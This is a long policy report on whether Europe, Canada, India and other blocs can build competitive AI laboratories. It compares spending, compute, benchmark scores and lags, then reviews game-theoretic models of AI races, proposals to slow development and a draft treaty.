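Von der Leyen had compared the gigafactory plan to CERN. Twelve European states founded the physics laboratory in 1954 to share accelerators that none of them could easily afford alone. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote. Most of the physicists who use CERN keep their jobs at universities elsewhere.

CERN had several advantages that an AI laboratory would lack. Particle collisions had no commercial market, so it never had to outpace a commercial rival or match industry salaries. Its members could publish everything, as its founding treaty requires, without giving away anything of great commercial or military value. They could also take their time. The Large Hadron Collider, its biggest machine, won approval in 1994, produced its first collisions in 2009 and is still in use, whereas AI chips lose much of their value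 within a few years. A frontier laboratory that published its models would also give hackers the abilities that made Anthropic limit access to Mythos. CERN's budget is about 1.4 billion Swiss francs a year, between 1 and 2 percent of what Leicht's laboratory would spend. CERN's approach suits research on testing and safeguards better, because most of those results become more useful when others use them.

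Airbus is a better comparison for a business. French and German manufacturers founded it in 1970, with government support, because neither could match the American aircraft makers alone. Brookings attributes Airbus's success to having its own balance sheet, responsibility for delivery and customers who placed binding orders. Gaia-X, the European cloud project, had none of these. Leicht borrows the ownership model, in which the public takes the early risk and keeps the shares.

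Airbus also had favourable conditions that neither plan can reproduce. Its founders already knew how to build airliners, and their first aircraft, the A300, filled a gap Boeing had left for a large twin-engined jet. State-owned airlines in France and Germany were early customers. Governments lent money for development and recovered it from sales. A successful airliner sells for decades, and an airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on one is slow to switch. But many companies can switch to another language model within weeks, and a year-old model has usually fallen well behind newer ones.

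Airbus grew despite depending on American parts, including the General Electric engines on its first A300s. The United States took its complaint about European subsidies to the World Trade Organization only in 2004 and imposed tariffs over it in 2019, by which time Airbus was as large as Boeing. An AI laboratory would probably face American pressure in its first year, when it would most need American chips.

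Cohere resembles Airbus more than either planned scheme does, because it is a working company with about 300 customers and two governments are taking stakes in it. But Canada's commitment is a little over 0.2 percent of Leicht's budget, and neither government has announced binding orders on the scale that Brookings recommends. Leicht thinks existing companies like Cohere have too little credibility with top researchers to be the basis for a frontier laboratory. He would buy them for their staff and data, but the $25 billion he allots for about half the sector would no longer cover Cohere alone at its October valuation.

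Airbus needed time as well as money. It went more than a year without a new order in the mid-1970s, until the American carrier Eastern Air Lines tried four A300s free of charge and then ordered 23 in 1978. Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Under Leicht's budget, an AI laboratory would spend about $10 billion a month while it waited for its first big customer.

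## What the blocs could build and run by December 2026

Mistral and Cohere were already selling models while governments debated a shared laboratory. How far the blocs trailed the leaders at the end of 2026 depends partly on the measure. Spending and chips are fairly easy to count, but a country can have plenty of either and still lack good AI. Test scores and customers' choices are better evidence of how good its AI is, though they are harder to collect.

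### Spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will probably spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, much of it for AI, according to Brookings. That is about $1.9 billion a day, a useful unit for measuring public programmes elsewhere:

| Programme | Public money | Position in December 2026 | Equal to the five companies' spending over |
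|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion | No winners, and no payment until a site opens | 6 days |
| Canada's investment in Cohere | Up to C$1.6 billion | Promised in stages | 16 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.25 billion | Five-year budget, approved in 2024 | 16 hours |
| Canada's public AI supercomputer | C$890 million | Lead organisation not yet named | 9 hours |
| LUMI-AI in Finland | €387.8 million | Contract signed | 6 hours |

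These sums are budgets and ceilings, so actual spending is lower still.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The American total includes Amazon's warehouses and equipment for ordinary cloud services, and part of it pays for data centres in Europe and India. Public programmes also try to attract private money, but even if investors added the €20 billion the Commission hopes for, the whole gigafactory plan would equal about 5 percent of what the five companies spend in a year.

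Revenue is also an unreliable guide to model quality. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, yet the best Chinese models are close behind the American ones.

### Computing power, by place and by owner

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and domestic production data that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries, including the EU members, Britain, Canada, Japan, India and the Gulf states, share the remaining 18 percent or so, which makes the European Central Bank's figure of less than 5 percent for Europe plausible.

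Customs records miss chips that smugglers bring in. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. The EU's seven gigafactories would together have 600,000 H100 equivalents at their minimum size:

(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000

Europe's largest AI infrastructure plan would therefore add about as much computing power as smugglers may already have delivered to China. This probably overstates Europe's addition, because EuroHPC's scores overrate new chips.

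Ownership is even more concentrated than location. The five hyperscalers in the spending figures held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese customers' share at just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Ownership data do not show where the machines are, because a company may build far from its headquarters.

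Google's data centre in Skien, for example, is in Norway but American-owned. This usually makes little difference to Norwegian customers, who get quick responses and can rely on Norwegian courts in a dispute. It matters when computing power is scarce or governments quarrel, because Google decides which customers get the chips and which models run on them, and it has to obey an American order like the one in June. Norway could cut off the electricity or even seize the building, but it would then have the machines without Google's software and engineers.

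The Danish company that runs Gefion can load any open-weight model onto the machine, although it rents space from an American landlord. Microsoft has rented much of the capacity at Nscale's site in Narvik, and other users will have to wait for the lease to end before they can use that share.

The difference weakens a popular argument for building data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to restrict a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. That could well be true if Europeans control the machines. Hosting Google's machines gives Europe less leverage, since Google could still use them for other customers if the US banned it from serving Europeans.

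The BRICS countries could in theory turn to Chinese hardware. But Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

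### Counting models

American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to South Korean science ministry figures cited by Brookings and based on Epoch AI's list. The earlier count of 50 American and 30 Chinese models was lower, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list after the year ends.

MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, uses Epoch AI's data to count large language models from 2024 and 2025. It lists 104 from the United States, 62 from China, nine from South Korea, six from Europe and two from Britain. South Korea has about 52 million people, a ninth of the EU's population, but produced more models than the whole EU, so Europe's gap cannot be only a matter of size.

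A count gives every model the same weight, whatever it cost to train. Weighting models by the computation used to train them makes the blocs look weaker. Poleg, who splits international projects evenly between the countries involved, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of that computation. As of late July, Schwab and colleagues placed both Mistral and Cohere below 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under Californian law. Developers rarely publish these numbers, so both findings rely on outside estimates.

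### Scores on one index

The testing company Artificial Analysis gives models the same tests and combines the results into an Intelligence Index scored out of 100. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), version 5 combines nine tests in four equally weighted fields (office work, coding, science and general knowledge). The company changed the tests several times in 2026, so only scores from the same version are comparable. Cohere's Command A+, for example, scored 37 in May and 6 in November, though the model had not changed.

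| Model | Developer's home | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | United States | – | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | United States | – | 59 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | – | 26 |
| Command A+ | Canada | – | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | United States | 53 | – |
| GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | China | 44 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 36 | – |
| K2 Horizon | United Arab Emirates | 31 | – |

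The version 4.3 scores date from September and October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place on version 5 when it came out in mid-November, so its score should lie between those of Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon.

Mistral Large 4, released in October, is the strongest European model on the index by a wide margin. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the company's previous best, Medium 3.5, only 5 points. Raschka finds that the new model scores about 41 out of 100 for office work but only 13 for science, so a company that wants help with contracts and spreadsheets would notice the gap less than a physics laboratory. Large open-weight models, including Large 4 and Command A+, have a median score of 23, according to Artificial Analysis' *Command A+*. Large 4 is slightly above that median, and Command A+ is far below it.

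Command A+ is good at avoiding invented answers, which its total score does not show. Artificial Analysis' *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) reported that it ranked first on this measure at its release, although it answered only 9 percent of the test's questions correctly. When it does not know the answer, it mostly declines to give one. Banks and ministries may prefer that to a more capable model that guesses.

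The UAE's K2 Horizon did well for an open model from outside China. It scored 13 points above the median for its size on version 4.3, but 13 points below the best Chinese models. The university behind it, MBZUAI (2026), published the training data and code along with the weights. Mistral and the Chinese developers usually keep their data private, so researchers elsewhere can learn much more from K2 Horizon.

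Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model has no score on version 5. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Sarvam's models tended to guess where other models would decline to answer, and so made up many answers. Russia's GigaChat 3 Ultra is harder to rank, but its design closely follows DeepSeek's V3, which was almost a year old when Sberbank released its preview.

Because most tests in the index are in English, it cannot measure how well Sarvam's models handle Tamil or Mistral's handle Polish. But American models also lead most Nordic language rankings, so better knowledge of local languages is unlikely to close a gap this large.

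### The lag in months

A lag is the time between the day a leading developer first reached a certain score and the day a follower matched it. Moonshot launched the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 16 July with 57 points on the version of the index then in use. The best model before June had 56 points, and Claude Fable 5 took the lead with 60 on 9 June (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3 was therefore about five weeks behind.

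When Artificial Analysis switched its index to harder tests in September, Kimi K3 went from three points behind Fable 5 to six. The old tests had probably become too easy to separate the best models clearly.

Mistral's lag requires an estimate, because Artificial Analysis did not run every older model through version 5. Command A+ provides a starting point. It has 6 points on version 5, and in May it matched Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released in mid-October 2025. A leading developer must therefore have been at about 6 points by then. LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)*, which republishes the scores, gives the end point, Gemini 4 Carbon's 59 on 28 October 2026, about 12.5 months later. If the leaders improved at a steady pace in between:

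(59 − 6) ÷ 12.5 months ≈ 4.2 points a month

(26 − 6) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 4.7 months

On this estimate, the leaders passed Mistral Large 4's 26 points in early March 2026, about eight months before Mistral did. If one of the larger American models had reached 6 points in April 2025, six months before Haiku, the same calculation gives a lag of about eleven and a half months. The leaders probably improved faster in 2026 than in 2025, in which case they passed 26 points later than March and the lag is shorter. A reasonable range for the lag is six months to a year.

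Command A+ was at least seven months behind when Cohere released it in May, and probably more, since Haiku was not Anthropic's best model in October 2025.

### Mistral as a developer and a landlord

Mistral lists access to Large 4 at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. Customers can also download the model and run it themselves. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in February 2026 that revenue was running at more than $400 million a year, compared with Cohere's $240 million in 2025.

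Mistral increasingly sells computing power as well as models. In March it borrowed $830 million from banks to buy 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris. By EuroHPC's scores, these equal about 63,000 H100s, more than two and a half times the capacity of JUPITER, Europe's best public machine for AI. At the time, the EU was still writing the rules for its gigafactory tender.

In August Mistral announced that customers could choose the region where their requests are processed, and presented this as a step towards Europe's control of its own AI. Mistral's service also offers GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z AI. A European bank can thus use a Chinese model through a French company without sending any data to China, but the technology is still Chinese and runs on American chips. Brookings doubts that a European developer can stand alone, citing Mistral's growing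 reliance on Nvidia for hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers.

Reselling makes sense for Mistral because the company earns money from its data centres even when a customer prefers someone else's model, and it learns to run large systems. The income could pay for the next model. But that income also makes Mistral less dependent on having a good model, and its lenders may prefer the steadier business of reselling.

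### Prices, choice and a fallback

The best evidence that new suppliers lower prices comes from Chinese open-weight models. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), three of them came close to the leading closed models in April at between a sixth and half of the price. It also reported that by July several American models had matched or undercut GLM-5.2's cost per task. The timing suggests that Chinese prices put pressure on American ones, but does not prove it, because American developers were also competing hard with each other. The number of developers with a model above 50 points rose from two to six between early June and mid-July.

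There is little sign that European models lower prices. Mistral Large 4 costs more than most of its direct rivals, as the median price among large open-weight models is $0.43 per million input tokens and $1.84 per million output tokens. Command A+, K2 Horizon and Sarvam's models were free to use through their developers when Artificial Analysis listed them. Free access helps people experiment, but it is a promotion or a subsidy and doesn't show what these companies could charge.

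Users have gained more choice. Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model small enough for people to run on their own machines, matched OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in August, according to the programmer Simon Willison.

No large group of users has yet had to fall back on these models, because Anthropic's older models stayed available in June. A European organisation that lost every American service could now switch to Mistral Large 4 or a Chinese open model for most office work. Quality would drop more on difficult programming and scientific tasks, and the organisation might not be able to rent enough chips in Europe if everyone else switched the same week.

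Evidence on who uses which model is thin. On Hugging Face, downloads of Chinese models outnumber those of EU models almost six to one, but automatic systems account for many downloads, and the figures exclude closed models such as ChatGPT. Microsoft, which sells competing products, estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 43 percent of the chatbot market in Russia, about 25 percent in Iran, between 11 and 14 percent in Ethiopia and several other African countries, and a small share in Europe. Russians and Iranians have trouble getting American services, so only the African figures reflect much free choice, and even there people may have chosen DeepSeek because its app costs nothing.

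### Where the blocs compete, and whether the gap is growing

China is the only BRICS member whose models compete near the frontier, and other members benefit mainly by downloading them. European and Canadian developers compete for customers who care more about control over their data than about having the highest-scoring model. Mistral can sell to a French ministry and Cohere to a German one because their models can run on the customer's own computers, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models cannot do. But Chinese open-weight models offer the same control at a lower price, so European developers depend partly on customers who refuse Chinese models for security reasons.

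Most of the blocs' new data centres rely on foreign technology. They rent out Nvidia chips by the hour, often to American companies. This is useful business for Norway and the UAE, which have cheap energy, but it adds little to what their own developers can do.

It is unclear whether the gap in models is growing. Mistral went from 5 points to 26 with one release, and its eight-month lag is no longer than it might have been a year or two ago. But when the leaders advance faster, a customer who waits eight months for the European version gives up more.

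The gap in computing power is growing. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The European tender sets its minimum sizes in fixed numbers of H100 equivalents. If that growth continues, a minimum-size gigafactory that opens at the end of 2028 will represent less than a sixth of the share of new chips it would have represented at the end of 2026, and each further year of delay will cut that share by another 60 percent.

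## Does another competitor make AI development safer? Models and arguments since 2013

Mistral trails the leading American developers by six months to a year, and Sarvam, India's best-known model developer, is probably further behind. Supporters of a joint laboratory want to close that gap. If they succeeded, another organisation could build the most dangerous models, but it could also insist on caution. Since 2013, researchers have modelled how extra competitors affect safety, and their answers conflict.

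### Skill, safety and the winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

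After that, only the winner's safety level, s, matters. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster if e = 1.

The maximum, μ, measures how much skill counts compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team with no skill can match the best possible team by dropping every precaution while the other keeps them all. If μ is 4, dropping every precaution closes only a quarter of that gap.

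### Two teams and three

Suppose that e is 0.5 and μ is 1, and that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because a successful AI of its own is worth e more than a rival's. The cost is ε/n, the extra chance of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

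s × e ÷ μ = 1/n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Two teams: s = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 2) = 1, so there is no risk of disaster

Three teams: s = 1 ÷ (0.5 × 3) = 0.67, so the risk is 33 percent

A small cut in safety improves a team's odds of winning by the same amount against one rival or two. But the cut adds risk only if the team wins, which happens half the time with one rival and a third of the time with two.

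The same method gives the risk of disaster when teams know more about each other, with e still at 0.5:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, three teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own skill | 56% | 63% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

A third team makes the race safer in one case, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Teams above a certain skill level then take full precautions, and those below it take fewer. On a scale of 0 to 4, that cut-off is 1.5 with two teams and 2 with three. The most skilled team always wins, so a disaster can happen only if every team is below the cut-off. The chance of that is 14 percent with two teams and 12.5 percent with three. A winner below the cut-off also tends to be closer to it with three teams, so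 it takes slightly more precautions.

When every team's skill is public, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so a lead of half a point allows full precautions. Adding a third team that is weaker than the runner-up changes nothing. The average risk still rises with three teams because some newcomers come in just behind the leader, which shrinks the average lead from a third of μ to a quarter.

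Armstrong and colleagues concluded that groups should merge where they can, and that teams are safest when nobody knows who is ahead.

### Laggards and secrecy

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their safety level only once. A state can also deploy a weaker, safer version. If one state is far behind, it waits. If it is close enough to win, but only by cutting corners, it takes that risk when it strongly fears the leader's victory, and the leader may take more risks in response. In that situation, the danger falls once the laggard has caught up.

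Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. By that reasoning, a European or Canadian laboratory would be a less dangerous pursuer than a Chinese one. President Trump's demands for Greenland and the June cut-off have given Europeans more reason to mind the United States winning the AI race, though hardly enough to consider that a catastrophe.

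*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from real people. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind pushed them towards risk, and their attitude to risk did not fully explain their choices. The danger fell only on the person who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about disasters that would harm all the rivals.

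Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) revisited the advice about secrecy in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* and found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead almost guarantees victory. When rivals learn each other's strength, some find that they are far apart and compete less, while others find that they are close and cut safety drastically.

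### Models with three or more competitors

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about the number of competitors. In his model, players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and disaster follows if any of them passes an unknown limit. All of them end up as reckless as the most reckless player, because a cautious player who held back would lose the prize without making anyone safer. The danger is greatest with two rivals, since in a larger field a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins.

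Under Polborn's formula, three rivals are safer than two only if the most reckless player would lose more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. If it would gain more by winning, the third rival increases recklessness.

Polborn later co-wrote a model in which extra firms are harmful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm splits limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect the outcome to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

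Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a race among identical laboratories whose AI can already do much of the research:

| Laboratories | Share of computing power spent on advancing capability | Months to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
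| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the differences between rows are more informative than the levels. The third laboratory adds 22 percentage points of risk, but the fourth adds only six because four laboratories already put all the computing power they can into the race.

In Gan's model, laboratories race harder when there are more of them, partly because he assumes that each causes a smaller share of the total danger. If every laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, new laboratories can make the others race less, as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rose with the number of laboratories in every case Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five.

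Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, treated the problem as one of trust. If firms see at once when a rival stops, they all stop by a definite point, however many there are. If stopping is hard to observe and a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, both may race until disaster. More rivals increase that doubt. If a firm is 80 percent sure that each of two rivals will stop, and their decisions are independent, it is only 64 percent sure that both will.

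Fudenberg and Koh's second model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests that catching up is fairly harmless in itself. The danger in the model depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety research, so a follower that races adds no danger until it catches up with the leader. Both firms then have to hold back, which is harder if either can hide what it has built.

In Gan's and Polborn's models, newcomers start level with everyone else, but a European or Indian laboratory would start behind. American companies are already racing one another for the lead, and Chinese developers are close behind. A newcomer eight months behind would change the leaders' behaviour only if they expected it to catch up, or if it took enough customers to make them hurry. For Europe and India, the size of the gap therefore matters more than the number of competitors.

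### The case for another competitor

More competitors could keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI considers such concentration one of the two main risks of AI, the other being that humans lose control of it. A third laboratory in a third jurisdiction would give governments another source of advice and users another provider. But if being first brings a decisive advantage, a laboratory eight months behind would do little to limit the winner's power. A government-owned laboratory could also concentrate power in the state, so it would need its own checks.

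A capable laboratory of its own might also give a government's safety demands more weight, because a threat to ban an unsafe model is more convincing if citizens have something else to use. Amodei makes a related claim for Anthropic, whose strategy he calls a "race to the top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

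The American blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also speeds up the race by taking part. He adds that, as Amodei admits, a company can set an example from second place. That helps the case for a European laboratory, which would not need to lead to show that a precaution works.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues support a version of this argument. They told UChicago Harris (2026) that a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed could make private rivals more cautious. But the project would have to be a serious contender and stay cautious even when politicians asked why it was behind. European governments have so far justified their spending by the need to catch up, which leaves them poorly placed to tell a laboratory to go slowly.

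The most practical argument for another competitor is that no single government could then cut off the whole supply of AI. For that purpose, Europe needs a usable model but not the best one. A developer six months behind the leaders can keep offices and hospitals running after another order like the one in June, without putting much pressure on the leaders. The exception is cybersecurity, as Mythos showed. A government that wants its own supply there needs a laboratory close enough to the leaders to add to the race.

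### The case against

The main objection to adding a competitor is that competition pushes firms to skimp on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a firm which delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one. It also warns that evidence on the long-term effect of voluntary safety measures is limited. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that a company that slows its own development cannot make its rivals slow theirs.

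Defenders of a new laboratory can reply that the race is already crowded, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would keep racing even if Europe stayed out. In Gan's model, adding a fourth laboratory also does less harm than adding a third. This reply weakens the objection to a laboratory that stays far behind the leaders, but not to the frontier laboratory that Leicht proposed, which would have to catch up fast to justify its cost. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the usual assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, because racing makes the rival more likely to race too.

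Another competitor could also spread dangerous abilities. Each additional company with a powerful model gives thieves another target and might release the model itself. The least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites a 2020 survey of 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Some of those projects dismissed safety concerns.

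European models would add little to the spread of AI capabilities today, because stronger Chinese models are already free to download. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier and become widely available. Europe would add more to the spread if its developers overtook the Chinese ones and still published their weights. They could test each model for dangerous abilities before release and keep some models private, but a private model does less for users who fear losing access.

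Gan argues for openness on the grounds that if every laboratory published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. Publishing finished models is a much weaker measure, since the developer keeps its methods and a head start. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the discoveries as well.

More laboratories would also be harder to check. *Who Can Say No?* cites as a precedent the 1987 agreement by Washington and Moscow to open missile bases to each other's inspectors, but that agreement had only two parties. If every party inspects every other, two parties need two sets of inspections, three need six and four need twelve.

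A common inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear material, avoids most of that. A European laboratory might be easier to inspect than a private American or Chinese one, because the AI Act already requires risk assessments and incident reports, and EuroHPC will audit the gigafactories. An Indian laboratory using chips scattered over many data centres would be harder to monitor.

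### The American proposals to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei asked for time for safety research to catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then setting common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, then coordinating with other governments. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but insisted that China must not take the lead.

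His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments before training, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes him rejecting a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

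On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

A ceiling of this kind would let followers catch up faster than a waiting period would. A European laboratory below the ceiling could keep going until it reached the leaders. As more laboratories did so, each would have to trust several rivals not to exceed the ceiling. Under a waiting period, a laboratory that started eight months behind and kept its own pace would still be five or six months behind after one wait.

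If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers might slow too, because followers learn from the leaders by copying their techniques, training on their models' answers and reusing their datasets. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not imitate American work. Mistral and Sarvam can learn from both American and Chinese companies, so a slowdown among the leading developers would probably slow them too.

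Restraint by only some companies achieves little in Gan's model. When one company slows down, its rivals slow down by less, and they may even speed up. With three companies, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what each company would have without it. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. The voluntary accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged.

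Any American law would apply to a Paris laboratory only through what the laboratory sold or did in the United States. Amodei's coordination among democracies would have to include the laboratory, which seems possible because Europe already has rules and a regulator. The American and Chinese governments are the larger obstacle. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony.

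### A treaty led by the United States and China

A stricter plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's executive council.

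The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence and require inspectors to watch any group of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent. People could keep using existing AI.

To keep to these limits, Europe and India would have to give up much of what they have planned. Training DeepSeek V3 took about three times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and Sarvam's chips could perform up to 20 times the limit. Denmark's Gefion, with 1,528 H100s, would become a monitored site. The gigafactories could run existing models but could not train the large European ones that justify much of their cost.

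Scher and colleagues expect that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They give a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, a couple of years before the next developer did. A formula from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, allows a rough check. If the follower gets no help from the leader, the number of months it needs to reach a frozen frontier is:

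T = 12 × log2[1 + (1 − 2^(−L/12)) ÷ √k]

L is the number of months the follower is behind, and k is its computing power as a fraction of the leader's. The formula assumes that everyone's computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root. If the leader has a million H100 equivalents, Mistral's data centre near Paris, with about 63,000, gives a k of roughly 1/16, and an eight-month lag gives:

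12 × log2[1 + 0.37 ÷ 0.25] ≈ 16 months

Mistral would need about 24 months against a leader with four million chips. If Mistral's position owes enough to imitation that its real lag is 14 months, it would need 20 months against a leader with a million. An Indian laboratory with Sarvam's 4,096 chips and a lag of a year would need about 38 months. These figures are illustrative, because the formula describes a period when AI does much of its own research, and European companies may not double their computing power so fast.

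On these numbers, an independent laboratory would not undermine a pause of a few months, but a pause of more than a year would need Europe's agreement, and one of three years would need India's. The United States and China could hardly hold back for long while a third country overtook them. Without such agreement, their alternatives to ending the pause would be sanctions or a chip blockade, and the draft treaty also allows members to disrupt dangerous development elsewhere.

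Gan's study of a pause between two countries shows why a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Chips accumulate while model development is stopped, so a country that breaks the agreement later needs less time to reach the frontier. In his main example, the pause stops being worth its monitoring cost after 18.9 months, and if that cost doubles, the pause isn't worthwhile even at the start. Each laboratory outside the agreement would also have to be monitored.

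Europe would have influence over such a treaty even without a frontier laboratory. Controls on chip production need Dutch cooperation because ASML is based in the Netherlands, and under the draft, states with specific leverage could join the council. India has less leverage over chips and more reason to object. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and it tested its own device in 1974. A halt that left the best models in American and Chinese hands would look to India like a similar arrangement.

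In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a bargain in which a laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is moderate. Europe and India could accept a limit on training in exchange for the leaders' medical and industrial AI, but both lost access in June without warning. Before signing, they would probably want copies of the models on their own machines and developers who could keep them running.

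## Have the blocs split AI safety rules? The record from 2023 to 2026

No major government has proposed a treaty as strict as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft. Since 2023, governments have met at AI summits and issued non-binding declarations. The signatories and the subject have changed from one summit to the next.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They promised to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what anyone could build.

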